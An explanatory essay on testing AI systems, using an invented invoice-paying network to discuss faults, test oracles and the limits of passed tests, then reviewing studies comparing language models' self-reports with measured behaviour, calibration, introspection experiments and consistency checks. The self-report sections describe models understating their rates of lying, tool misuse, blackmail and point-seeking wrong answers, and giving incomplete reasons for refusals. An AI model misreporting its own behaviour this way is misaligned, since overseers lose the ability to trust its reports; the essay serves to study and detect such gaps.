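# Testing whether an AI system reasons consistently and recognises correctly, and what passed tests leave unproved

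## What is being tested, and what counts as a fault

Testing a computer system means running it on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. Engineers have long tested ordinary software this way, and they now test artificial intelligence (AI) systems this way too. Most of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Before release, and often at regular intervals afterwards, the developer runs a fixed set of checks called routine diagnostics. A system that passes these checks may still have a hidden fault, and a buyer or regulator usually has no other evidence about whether it does.

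Nearly every such system has to both recognise and reason. Recognition means identifying what is in front of it, such as a spoken word, a pedestrian or a figure on a page. Reasoning means drawing conclusions from what it has recognised and from whatever rules apply, and those conclusions should be consistent with one another. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) treats perception and reasoning as separate functions and reports a gradual shift towards modular designs that keep them apart. In many systems now in use, though, a single network does both, and nobody can identify which part does which, so testers have to assess each function through the system's behaviour.

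### An invoice reader with two faults

In an invented example, a system pays a company's bills. A clerk photographs each invoice. The system reads the supplier, date and amount from the photograph, then applies the company's payment rules. One rule requires a manager's signature for any invoice of €10,000 or more.

An engineer could build this from two programs, a text reader that writes the amount into a file and a rule program that picks it up from there, and could test each alone. In a single neural network the photograph goes in at one end and "pay" or "hold" comes out at the other, with no file in the middle. If the network pays a €12,500 invoice without a signature, the output does not tell anyone whether it misread the figure or misapplied the rule. A tester can still try to pull the two apart by giving the network the same invoice as typed text. If it now holds the payment, the reading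 was probably to blame; if it still pays, suspicion falls on the rule. (Only "probably", because the network may process typed text quite differently from a photograph.)

Whichever it was, the wrong payment is a failure, meaning a wrong output or action that someone could observe. The defect behind it is a fault, which exists whether or not it has caused a wrong output yet. Both terms come from dependability engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) puts a third term between them, error, meaning a wrong state inside the system that may or may not reach the outside. It calls a fault dormant as long as it causes no error.

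In this example, the invoice network has two faults. The first is that it treats an invoice for exactly €10,000 as under the limit. Its routine diagnostics consist of a thousand invoices from the company's archive and a few awkward cases that an engineer wrote, including an invoice for exactly €10,000. The network answers "pay" where the rule requires "hold", which gives the developer a failure to work from.

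The second fault is that the network misreads amounts written with an apostrophe. Swiss suppliers often write twelve and a half thousand as 12'500.00. The archive holds no invoices from Switzerland, so the network was trained without any apostrophes and reads only the digits after the mark. It takes the amount to be €500, correctly compares this with the limit, and sends €500 without a signature. The diagnostics contain no apostrophes either, so the network can pass them every month for years, and the fault has no effect until the company takes on a supplier in Zürich who bills in euros.

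Avižienis and colleagues count a system as failing if it does not do what its specification requires, or if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. This system was for paying invoices, so a developer has little room to excuse its mishandling of apostrophes on the grounds that nobody promised it would handle them.

### Where the right answers come from

A tester needs something to check an output against before calling it wrong. Engineers call this the test oracle, and it can be an answer key, a rule or an expert's judgement. The oracle for the €10,000 invoice was the payment rule, and the oracle for the reading of amounts was a column of figures that clerks had typed in when they paid the old invoices.

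Some oracles are easy to obtain. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of oracles built on language models, uses the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, where everyone knows the right answers. For some mathematical problems, a separate program can compute the answers exactly. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) compares a language model's answers about a decision problem with results computed this way. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers ready, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. This difficulty is called the oracle problem.

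Testers have partial substitutes. They can state a condition that any right output must meet (a leap year must be divisible by 4). They can use a consistency check, which tests whether a system's answers fit together under a rule the answers must obey. Or they can run two programs that ought to agree and investigate every disagreement, but *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) warns that the two may share a mistake. Two invoice readers trained on the same archive would very likely both fail on the apostrophe, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

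The usual oracle for a learned system is a held-out test set, a set of examples that the developer keeps out of training and uses only to measure performance. A network can memorise its training examples, so a good score on those may reflect only memorisation. A good score on held-out invoices shows that the network can handle invoices it has never seen, provided they are the same sort as the ones it was tested on. The training and test invoices are usually alike because the developer took both from one archive, so whatever the archive lacks is missing from both.

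The archive can also be wrong. Suppose that for one supplier the clerks always typed the amount before tax. The network learns to do the same, and because the answer key contains the same error, the network gets full marks even though the supplier is underpaid. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) notes that in machine learning the data serve as the oracle, and the data do not always represent the problem correctly. A learning program with no bugs can therefore still produce a system that does the wrong thing. The test procedure is also unlikely to reveal the clerks' error. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) observes that every test run uses the oracle and none of them tests it, so its faults don't show up in the results.

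Routine diagnostics often include one more kind of oracle, the system's own past behaviour. Engineers record what the current version does and raise an alarm if a later version does something else. This is a good way to catch damage from an update, but as *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) points out, it cannot reveal a fault that was already present at the time of recording, since the recording counts as correct. If such a check had included a Swiss invoice, an update that fixed the misreading would have set off the alarm.

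All of these are black-box tests, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. White-box inspection means examining the weights, the activity inside the network or the training data. It can be simple. A search of the training archive for amounts with an apostrophe would take minutes and find none, and the tester would learn more about the second fault from it than from another ten thousand held-out invoices from the same archive. However, somebody would have to think of searching for apostrophes.

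### Why a pass counts for less than a failure

One genuine failure refutes the claim that a system is free of faults, but no number of passes proves it while some inputs remain untried. The best-known statement of this asymmetry comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969 for a NATO conference on software engineering near Rome. The conference report, *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970), records him making the remark in discussion: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." He was replying to the American computer scientist Alan Perlis, who had argued that much of the complexity of programs is spurious and that a number of properly studied test cases would exhaust the problem.

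Dijkstra gave the reasoning behind the reply in the second edition of *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), using the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Each number can have 2^27 values, which makes 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 million billion. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. (His *On the reliability of programs* assumes 2^14 multiplications a second, which gives 2^40 seconds, or some 30,000 years.) The circuit will perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody knows beforehand which ones it will perform, so its users need all of them to be right. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only sample, and a sample can miss an entire class of critical cases.

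Taken literally, the remark goes too far. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that testing every possible input does prove correctness when the set of inputs is finite. If the invoice network also accepted typed amounts in whole euros from 0 to 20,000, a computer could test all 20,001 and establish whether the answers are all correct, provided the network always gives the same answer to the same input. Testing every possible photograph is infeasible, because a greyscale picture of one million pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256^1,000,000 forms. That number has more than 2.4 million digits, compared with 17 for 2^54. Nearly all of those pictures are noise, but nobody can list the ones that look like invoices and test only those.

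Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. Someone who knows how a program works can argue that if certain cases come out right, all the others must as well. In the discussion that Buxton and Randell record, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare similarly proposed that tests should establish the starting points of a proof and the proof should cover the rest. Peter Lucas, who worked on such proofs at IBM's laboratory in Vienna, told the same meeting that an attempt at proof had found a fault in a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions). The compiler's writers and the product test had both missed it. Asked how often such obscure errors turn up in practice, Lucas answered that nobody knows. John Reynolds added that they become more likely to appear with time and wider use.

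Perlis's view was reasonable, because a few cases can stand for the rest if there is good reason to think the program treats the rest the same way. An ordinary program's code can provide that reason. A neural network's code provides very little evidence of this, because it consists mostly of instructions for multiplying and adding. It would be the same for a network that handles apostrophes correctly and for one that does not. The difference is in the weights, which no engineer wrote and nobody can read the way they read a program. Sifakis describes such systems as learning from data "rather than being defined by design".

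Recognition also lacks a specification. The payment rule fits in a sentence, but nobody can write down in full what makes a pattern of grey dots an amount of €12,500, which is why the developer used examples. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* concludes that learned systems have no defined expected values to compare their outputs with. It adds that a system which goes on learning in use may later give a different output for the same test input, so a pass may not remain valid. Applying the test results to untested invoices therefore relies on the assumption that future invoices will resemble those in the test set, which is false for the supplier in Zürich. Where the assumption holds, how much a given number of passes shows is a statistical question.

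A single failure refutes "this system has no faults" only if the failure is genuine, which requires a legible photograph and a correct answer key. Developers of learned systems also often make a weaker claim, such as that the system reads 99 invoices in 100 correctly. One misread invoice is consistent with that claim. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) accordingly holds that one or a few wrong results from a learned system do not necessarily indicate a bug. This is right, but an accuracy rate can hide a pattern. If the misread invoice is sometimes a blurred one and sometimes a crumpled one, the developer may reasonably accept the errors. If it is always the Swiss one, as with the supplier who received €500, the system has a fault even if it achieves the advertised 99 per cent.

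Even a clear pattern does not show where the defect is. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) lists the data (where the apostrophe fault is), the learning program and the underlying software framework as places where the defect may be, whereas testers of ordinary software look for it in the code.

### Who says that the system works

Assurances that an AI system works come from the system itself and from its developer. Many systems can produce self-reports, which are statements about their own abilities, confidence, reasoning or behaviour. If asked about the Zürich invoice, the network might output that it has read the amount and is 98 per cent confident, but the same weights that produced the misreading would also have produced that confidence.

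The developer knows far more, because it has the training data, the results it chose not to publish and the complaints from customers, but it also has a product to sell. Sifakis complains that large technology companies use terms such as "responsible AI" and "aligned AI" in their marketing as essential attributes of their products, whereas people's trust in traditional systems rests on evidence. He also holds that tests of behaviour cannot establish such attributes, because a system would have to act intentionally and answer for its actions to have them. That may be true of "responsible". But reading invoices correctly and applying a payment rule are behaviours, so someone else can check an assurance about them from either source.

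Evidence about whether an AI system reasons consistently and recognises correctly can come from comparing its self-reports with its behaviour, from controlled tests of reasoning and recognition, from the statistics of passed tests, and from the records of systems already in use. Auditors can also examine the tests themselves, mathematicians can sometimes prove that a network has a stated property, and experimenters can plant a fault on purpose to see whether a test finds it. For each kind of evidence, the question is what it could and could not have revealed.

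## Experiments that compare what AI systems say about themselves with what they do

A tester can treat the invoice network's 98 per cent confidence in a misread amount as a prediction and check it against the outcome. Testers can also check broader claims by asking a system how often it would do something, putting it in that situation many times, and comparing its answer with the measured rate. Most recent experiments of this kind use language models, which are networks trained to continue text, because they can answer such questions in ordinary sentences. Reliable answers would save developers a lot of work, because behavioural tests are slow to build and cover only a small part of what a system will meet in use.

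### Asking a model to predict its own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared what models say about themselves with what they do, using nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model entries from six laboratories. Six entries were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. Two evaluations measured knowledge of exam subjects and demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole. Three measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, picks a wrong answer because it earns more points, or lies under pressure. The remaining four gave the model tools or a role to play and counted how often it misused the tools, broke an airline's booking policy, handed an insistent customer over to a human, or committed acts such as blackmail.

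Each evaluation has many conditions. In the evaluation of how often a model drops correct answers, each condition is an exam subject. The model answers questions in that subject, a simulated user insists on a different option, and the measured rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model then drops. For the self-report, the model receives a separate question with a description of the situation and states in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer.

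The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions. It is +1 if the predictions rise in exact step with the measurements and 0 if the two are unrelated. It therefore measures whether a model can tell in which subjects it gives way more often, and is unaffected by whether its predictions are too high or too low overall. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores 0. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the smaller models, did so, predicting 0 per cent throughout.

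| What the questioner supplied | Who answered, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | A different model, about the first | +0.28 |
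| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. When models could see the exact items, asking about "capable AI agents in general" predicted a model's behaviour as well as asking about "you", and the other models' answers about themselves predicted it better than the model's own answers. Blandfort and Pawar also scored each model's answers against every other model's behaviour. If a model had private information about itself, its answers should fit its own behaviour best. They fitted its own behaviour at +0.27 and the others' at +0.25. The average measured behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers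 did, at +0.53.

Similarity between the models may explain why self-reports were weak on exam knowledge, since models find the same subjects hard and only about 4 per cent of the reliably measurable variation belonged to the particular model. But self-reports were also weak on the airline policy, where that share was about 97 per cent. The airline evaluation is a hard test for any forecaster, though, because the question shows only the opening of a long conversation. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that nothing in training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. The larger models gave no better self-reports than the smaller ones, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

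Measured rates are noisy, so even a perfect predictor would fall short of +1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how far short, and excluded cases where noise obscured the differences between conditions. Self-predictions made with the exact items in view still captured less than a third of what was attainable. They also wrote down thirteen claims before scoring the final data. Nine held, one held in part, and three failed. The central claim, about questions with and without "you", was not among the failures.

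The word "you" did change the level of the answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, models gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description and by 9 when they had the exact items. On exam knowledge, where a high rate is good, they gave higher rates for themselves, so the effect is flattery and not a general preference for low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar ran this analysis after seeing the final data, so it is weaker evidence than the correlations. Some errors were large, though. On misuse of tools, self-reports averaged 42 percentage points below the measured rates. On picking wrong answers for points, a small Gemini model's average prediction fell from 75 per cent to zero once the question spelled out the behaviour.

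Instead of asking a model what it would do, researchers can watch it in similar situations. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write 25 scripted scenarios for most conditions, based on the same short description. They ran the model under test through each scenario twice and used a third model to grade what it did. This was the most resource-intensive prediction method in the study, yet it reached a correlation of only +0.14, compared with +0.16 for a question about AI agents in general based on the same description.

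The scenarios worked well in one evaluation, on blackmail, where they reached +0.56 and beat every other method. Giving the scenario writer the real test items to copy from lowered that result to +0.27. The copies had the right format, an inbox full of emails, but seldom recreated the pressure that had produced the harmful choice, so models behaved well in them. A behavioural test can therefore predict as poorly as a question if it uses the wrong situations. A developer who tested a model on mock Swiss invoices without the apostrophes would have the same problem.

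### A questionnaire written for language models

Many earlier comparisons gave models personality questionnaires written for people, so a mismatch with behaviour could mean that human traits are unsuitable for describing language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, removed that explanation by writing 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The answers fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

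He then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary user requests. 151 people rated 300 of the replies for the five traits, and three AI judges rated all 2,500. The people and the AI judges agreed moderately well about which models were more guarded or more verbose, with an average correlation of 0.51, so there were real differences for the models to report. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, it was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but the raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

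Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. Noise in the human ratings limited how high the correlation could be, and 0.40 is about 71 per cent of that limit. However, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and models that described themselves as wordy did not write noticeably more words (correlation 0.12). The self-reports seem to have tracked how much unrequested material readers noticed.

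Contreras asks whether models that describe themselves as more cautious than others actually are, whereas Blandfort and Pawar ask whether one model can tell where it will behave worse. In both studies, the answer is close to no. Contreras tested only 25 models, so he cannot exclude a moderate correlation for any single trait. In his study, the models' answers within each of the five groups were consistent enough to pass the standard checks for questionnaires, but they still did not match behaviour.

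The choice of graders may also matter. Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's ratings. The only statistical test supporting this difference had a borderline result, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, a developer who used AI judges to check a model's self-description would see it confirmed when human readers would not confirm it.

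### Stated preferences that did predict behaviour

Other experiments have found self-reports that predict behaviour well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute asked five leading models to choose between 72 possible recipients of donations, two at a time, and built a ranking for each model. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked the same models which of two recipients to give money to. The rankings closely predicted the advice, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98.

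That figure is high, but the case was easy. "Which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, the prompt acknowledged that the choice was subjective, and the researchers supplied the opening words of compliance so that the models would answer at all. When the researchers left those words out, all five models refused more often for recipients they had ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. These refusals are stronger evidence because nobody had asked the models to act on their preferences.

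The preferences had much less effect on the quality of a model's work. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended slightly the other way, and two showed no clear difference. On longer, multi-step tasks, the researchers found no effect.

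*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar gap. Rankings fitted to the choices of seven models, one per model, correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices between outcomes, but the preferences did not carry over into the models' behaviour in the same way. The form of the question also affects the size of such gaps. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that a forced choice between two options mixes a model's real preferences with other influences.

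Blandfort and Pawar object that studies on both sides of this dispute lacked a prediction made without consulting the model. If all five models in the donation experiment favoured the same recipients, one model's ranking would predict another model's advice nearly as well as that model's own ranking would. The donation result would then still help predict advice but would not show that a model has special knowledge of itself.

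### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is a narrower kind of self-report, and it is easier to check because each answer is right or wrong. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence should be correct.

Suppose the invoice network reads ten amounts, gives each a confidence of 90 per cent, and gets seven right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Testers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Here the seven correct readings contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each and the three wrong ones 0.9² = 0.81 each, for an average of 0.25. If the network had given 70 per cent every time, it would have been calibrated and scored 0.21, but its confidence would not have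 helped anyone find the three wrong readings, because every reading had the same number. A network that gave 95 per cent for the seven correct readings and 10 per cent for the three wrong ones would score about 0.005.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Each question had four options, so guessing at random and stating 25 per cent confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the fifteen did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either about 25 per cent or above 80 per cent. Because the Brier score rewards correct answers as well as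 well-calibrated confidence, part of the difference between models comes from how many questions they answered correctly.

Some questions had answers that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. The better models put their chance of being right on these at 25 per cent, but they were right more often than that. This underconfidence is harmless for most uses.

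Confidence was much less reliable on harder material. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. After they removed the problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The stated probabilities averaged 61.7 per cent, which implied about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50 per cent every time.

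Some of this overestimation comes from the design. The model selected problems by its own estimates of success, and selecting this way tends to favour problems whose chances have been overestimated. The estimates were still informative, since the model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave a chance of 75 per cent or more, and five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the numbers can help to decide which problems to try first but should not be read as probabilities. Even the ranking is rough, because there were only nine successes and several of the problems shared a method of proof.

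Small models may be unable to rank their answers by confidence at all. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A language model also assigns a probability to each possible next word as it writes, and a measure computed from those probabilities separates right from wrong answers substantially better than the model's stated confidence. So the network contains some information about its own mistakes that its stated confidence leaves out, and a tester with access to the probabilities can use that information directly.

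### Explanations and introspection

If someone asks the invoice network why it paid the bill from Zürich, it may answer that the amount was below the limit. To find out whether an explanation describes the actual cause, a tester usually has to look inside the network or change something and see whether the output changes.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that models can fail to describe accurately the internal mechanisms they use to do arithmetic. Training text contains many explanations of how to add two numbers by carrying the one, and a model can repeat that explanation whatever its weights do with the digits. A model can therefore give the right sum and describe a valid method of addition that is not the one it used. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, likewise hold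 that a model's account of how it composed a piece of creative writing is not a valid case of introspection.

The donation experiment shows that a model's stated reasons can be checked against its behaviour without access to the network's internals. One of the five models explained 87 to 94 per cent of its refusals by a need to stay neutral, whichever recipients were involved. Yet Slama and colleagues found that all five models, including this one, refused more often when they had ranked the recipients low. A rule of neutrality would not produce that pattern, so the stated reason was at best incomplete.

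People make similar mistakes. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap what a person chose for something else, and the person may fail to notice and then explain a choice they never made. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reviews this research and distinguishes reporting the information one was attending to during a task from explaining why one made a decision, which requires further inference. This distinction seems useful for machines too, because unreliable explanations do not show that such reports are equally unreliable.

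Lindsey, of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested something like the first kind. He recorded a model's activations (the numbers passing between its layers) while it processed text in capital letters, and subtracted its activations on a control text to get a pattern that roughly represents "all capitals". He added this pattern to the activations during an unrelated conversation, told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. With the pattern added at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected it and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) adds that there were no false alarms in 100 control trials, in which nothing was injected.

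These figures make a report of an injected thought far more informative than a denial. In 100 trials with an injected concept and 100 without, about 20 of the first group would produce a correct report and none of the second group would produce a report, so a report is very likely true. If the other 180 trials all produce denials, 80 of those denials are wrong, so a denial lowers the chance that a concept was injected only from 50 to 44 per cent.

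The injection shows that the model's report depends on its internal state, which ordinary conversation can't establish. The model also answered before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept to it. Lindsey nevertheless calls the ability highly unreliable and cautions that injected patterns are unlike anything that occurs in normal use. The same dependence can also produce a false report. In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later described the word as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model said it had intended the word.

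Training can raise the success rate. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa trained models that detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections and named 71.2 per cent of concepts they had not met in training, without false alarms. Other researchers doubt that a model must examine itself to do well on such tasks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that a simple statistical rule, given only the numerical encoding of the input, did as well as the models' own reports in the experiments it examined. Asking a model about its state can also change that state. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that models' numerical ratings of their own emotion-like states mostly reflected the state after that change.

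Experiments on self-prediction also conflict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Binder and colleagues, in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The survey also describes a study by Song and colleagues, who compared models' judgements about grammar with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

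Blandfort and Pawar offer a way to reconcile some of these results. Training can teach a model to report a property of a single reply, such as its second word, because that property is present in the computation that produces the reply, whereas a rate over hundreds of situations is not present in any one computation. When they trained four models on each model's own measured behaviour, the models learned to predict it better. But the improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of question, and the training also changed the behaviour, so a model might partly describe how it behaved before the training.

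### When a self-report counts as evidence

A self-report becomes evidence once someone has compared many reports of the same kind, from the same version of the system, with what happened. Stated confidence can meet this standard. The invoice company could collect a thousand readings with their stated confidences and check them against the true amounts. If 90 out of 100 readings stated with 98 per cent confidence were right, the clerks could treat 98 per cent as meaning 90. Supporting a claim that the system has special knowledge of itself would also require its reports to be more accurate than predictions made without asking it.

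Without such a record, a self-report can still help testers decide what to check first. The company could have a clerk check the readings with the lowest reported confidence, and a mathematician could start with the conjectures the model rated highest. If a model says it would break a rule in some situation, a tester can set up that situation and see what the model does. Admissions also need checking, because Blandfort and Pawar found that wording the question to extract more of them made the predictions less accurate. An untested denial deserves little weight because self-reports tend to flatter the system. Where no direct test is possible, Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general or using the measured behaviour of a similar model.

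A good record is evidence only about the kinds of cases it includes. The company's archive contains no apostrophes, so the network could be perfectly calibrated on all thousand readings and still assign 98 per cent confidence to the claim that the supplier in Zürich wants €500.

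## Tests of reasoning that need no answer key

The invoice company could judge its network's stated confidence only because clerks had typed in the true amounts. Many questions put to AI systems have no known answer to check against. Nobody can look up whether women will hold half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and no human player can say exactly how good a difficult chess position is. Consistency checks still work in such cases. The tester chooses a rule that correct answers must obey, writes two or more questions linked by that rule, asks the system each one separately, and counts how often the answers break the rule.

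### From the sine function to language models

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and the rule a metamorphic relation. Suppose a program computes sines to 100 digits and the tester has no table to check them against. The sine of x equals the sine of π − x, so the tester can run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding explains, the program has a fault, although the tester still doesn't know the sine of 1.234.

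The method comes from *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), which demonstrated it on short programs with known mistakes. One program finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way links. It reported a route of length 34 from point c to point a, which is hard to verify in a large network. But the shortest route back from a to c must have the same length, and the two legs on either side of an intermediate stop must add up to 34. Running the program on these other routes exposed a mistake in the line that updates distances. Chen and colleagues used each passed test, which testers usually set aside, as the starting point for new tests.

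Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that a program is correct than failing it is that the program is wrong. A program that returned zero for every number, or twice the right value, would still satisfy the sine rule.

The invoice company could use the method by printing one invoice twice, with the amount written as 12,500.00 and as 12'500.00, and checking that the network makes the same decision both times. The network would hold the first and pay the second, which would reveal the fault without anyone looking up what the supplier is owed.

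For systems that answer questions in words, most rules come from logic or from probability theory:

| Rule | Linked questions | What correct answers must obey |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will the supplier deliver on Friday? Will it fail to deliver on Friday? | The two probabilities add up to 1 |
| Paraphrase | Is a signature necessary? Does a manager have to sign? | The answers are the same |
| Contraposition | Does every invoice that needs a signature come to at least €10,000? Is every invoice below €10,000 free of the need for one? | Both are true or both are false |
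| Transitivity | Is A heavier than B? Is B heavier than C? Is A heavier than C? | If the first two answers are yes, so is the third |
| Sum to one | How likely is each of three bidders to win a contract that one of them must win? | The three probabilities add up to 1 |

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 rules for 24 language tasks. Many require the answer to stay the same after a small change to the text, such as replacing a word with a synonym or swapping two letters.

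### Chess engines and early forecasts

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed the method for AI systems that are better at a task than the people testing them. Their main example was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. It rates a position between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). A novice who cannot judge whether a rating of 0.3 is right can still recognise when two ratings ought to match. If White and Black swap positions and turns, the player to move has the same prospects as before. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, turning the board should not change the rating. If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the rating either.

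Leela usually passed. When the researchers swapped the two sides in 400,000 positions from real games, the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 0.4 per cent of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.01 per cent. It did worse on 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, where turning or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent. Some failures were large. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move it put the chance at zero.

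Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling with an algorithm that bred positions to maximise the disagreement, and found up to nine times as many large failures. So a low violation rate on random positions is weak evidence of how bad the worst positions are.

They then tested forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long since superseded. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but GPT-4's total was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9 per cent of 175 pairs. Paraphrasing a question changed its forecast by more than 0.2 in 12.5 per cent of cases. For some sporting records, it forecast a worse record in a later year than in an earlier one, which is impossible because a record only changes when somebody beats it.

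The highest violation rate, 58.8 per cent, was for Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of A given B, times the probability of B, must equal the probability of B given A, times the probability of A. This rate is not comparable with the others because the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two products. A difference of 0.04 was therefore enough to count as a strong violation, compared with 0.2 for negation.

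### Betting against a forecaster

A common unit for all the rules would solve this problem, and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses money. Suppose a system gives 60 per cent to an event and 60 per cent to its opposite, and will trade at those prices. A trader sells it two bets for 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the event happens and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The system pays $1.20 and collects one dollar whatever happens, so it loses 20 cents. If it had quoted 40 per cent for both, the trader would instead buy the two bets for 80 cents and collect the dollar. Traders call a sure profit of this kind arbitrage.

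The published measure uses a more elaborate market. The trader moves each quoted probability to a new value. If the statement turns out true, the trader receives the logarithm of the new value minus the logarithm of the old one, and if it turns out false, the same calculation applies to the probability of its being false. The inconsistency score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For two quotes of 60 per cent, the best move is to bring both down to 50. On the statement that comes true the trader loses ln(0.6/0.5), about 0.182. On the other the trader gains ln(0.5/0.4), about 0.223. The sure profit is 0.041 whichever statement is true. If a and b are the probabilities quoted for an event and its opposite, the general formula is

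score = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

The logarithms matter when a quote is close to 0 or 100 per cent. Quotes of 50 and 60 per cent and quotes of 89 and 1 per cent both miss a total of 100 by ten points, and simple one-dollar bets would cost the system ten cents in either case. The logarithmic score is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, because the difference between a 1 per cent chance and an 11 per cent chance matters more than the difference between 50 and 60.

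Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models against ten rules and counted any score of 0.01 or more as a violation. OpenAI's o1-mini, among the best reasoning models at the time, broke the negation rule in more than half of cases.

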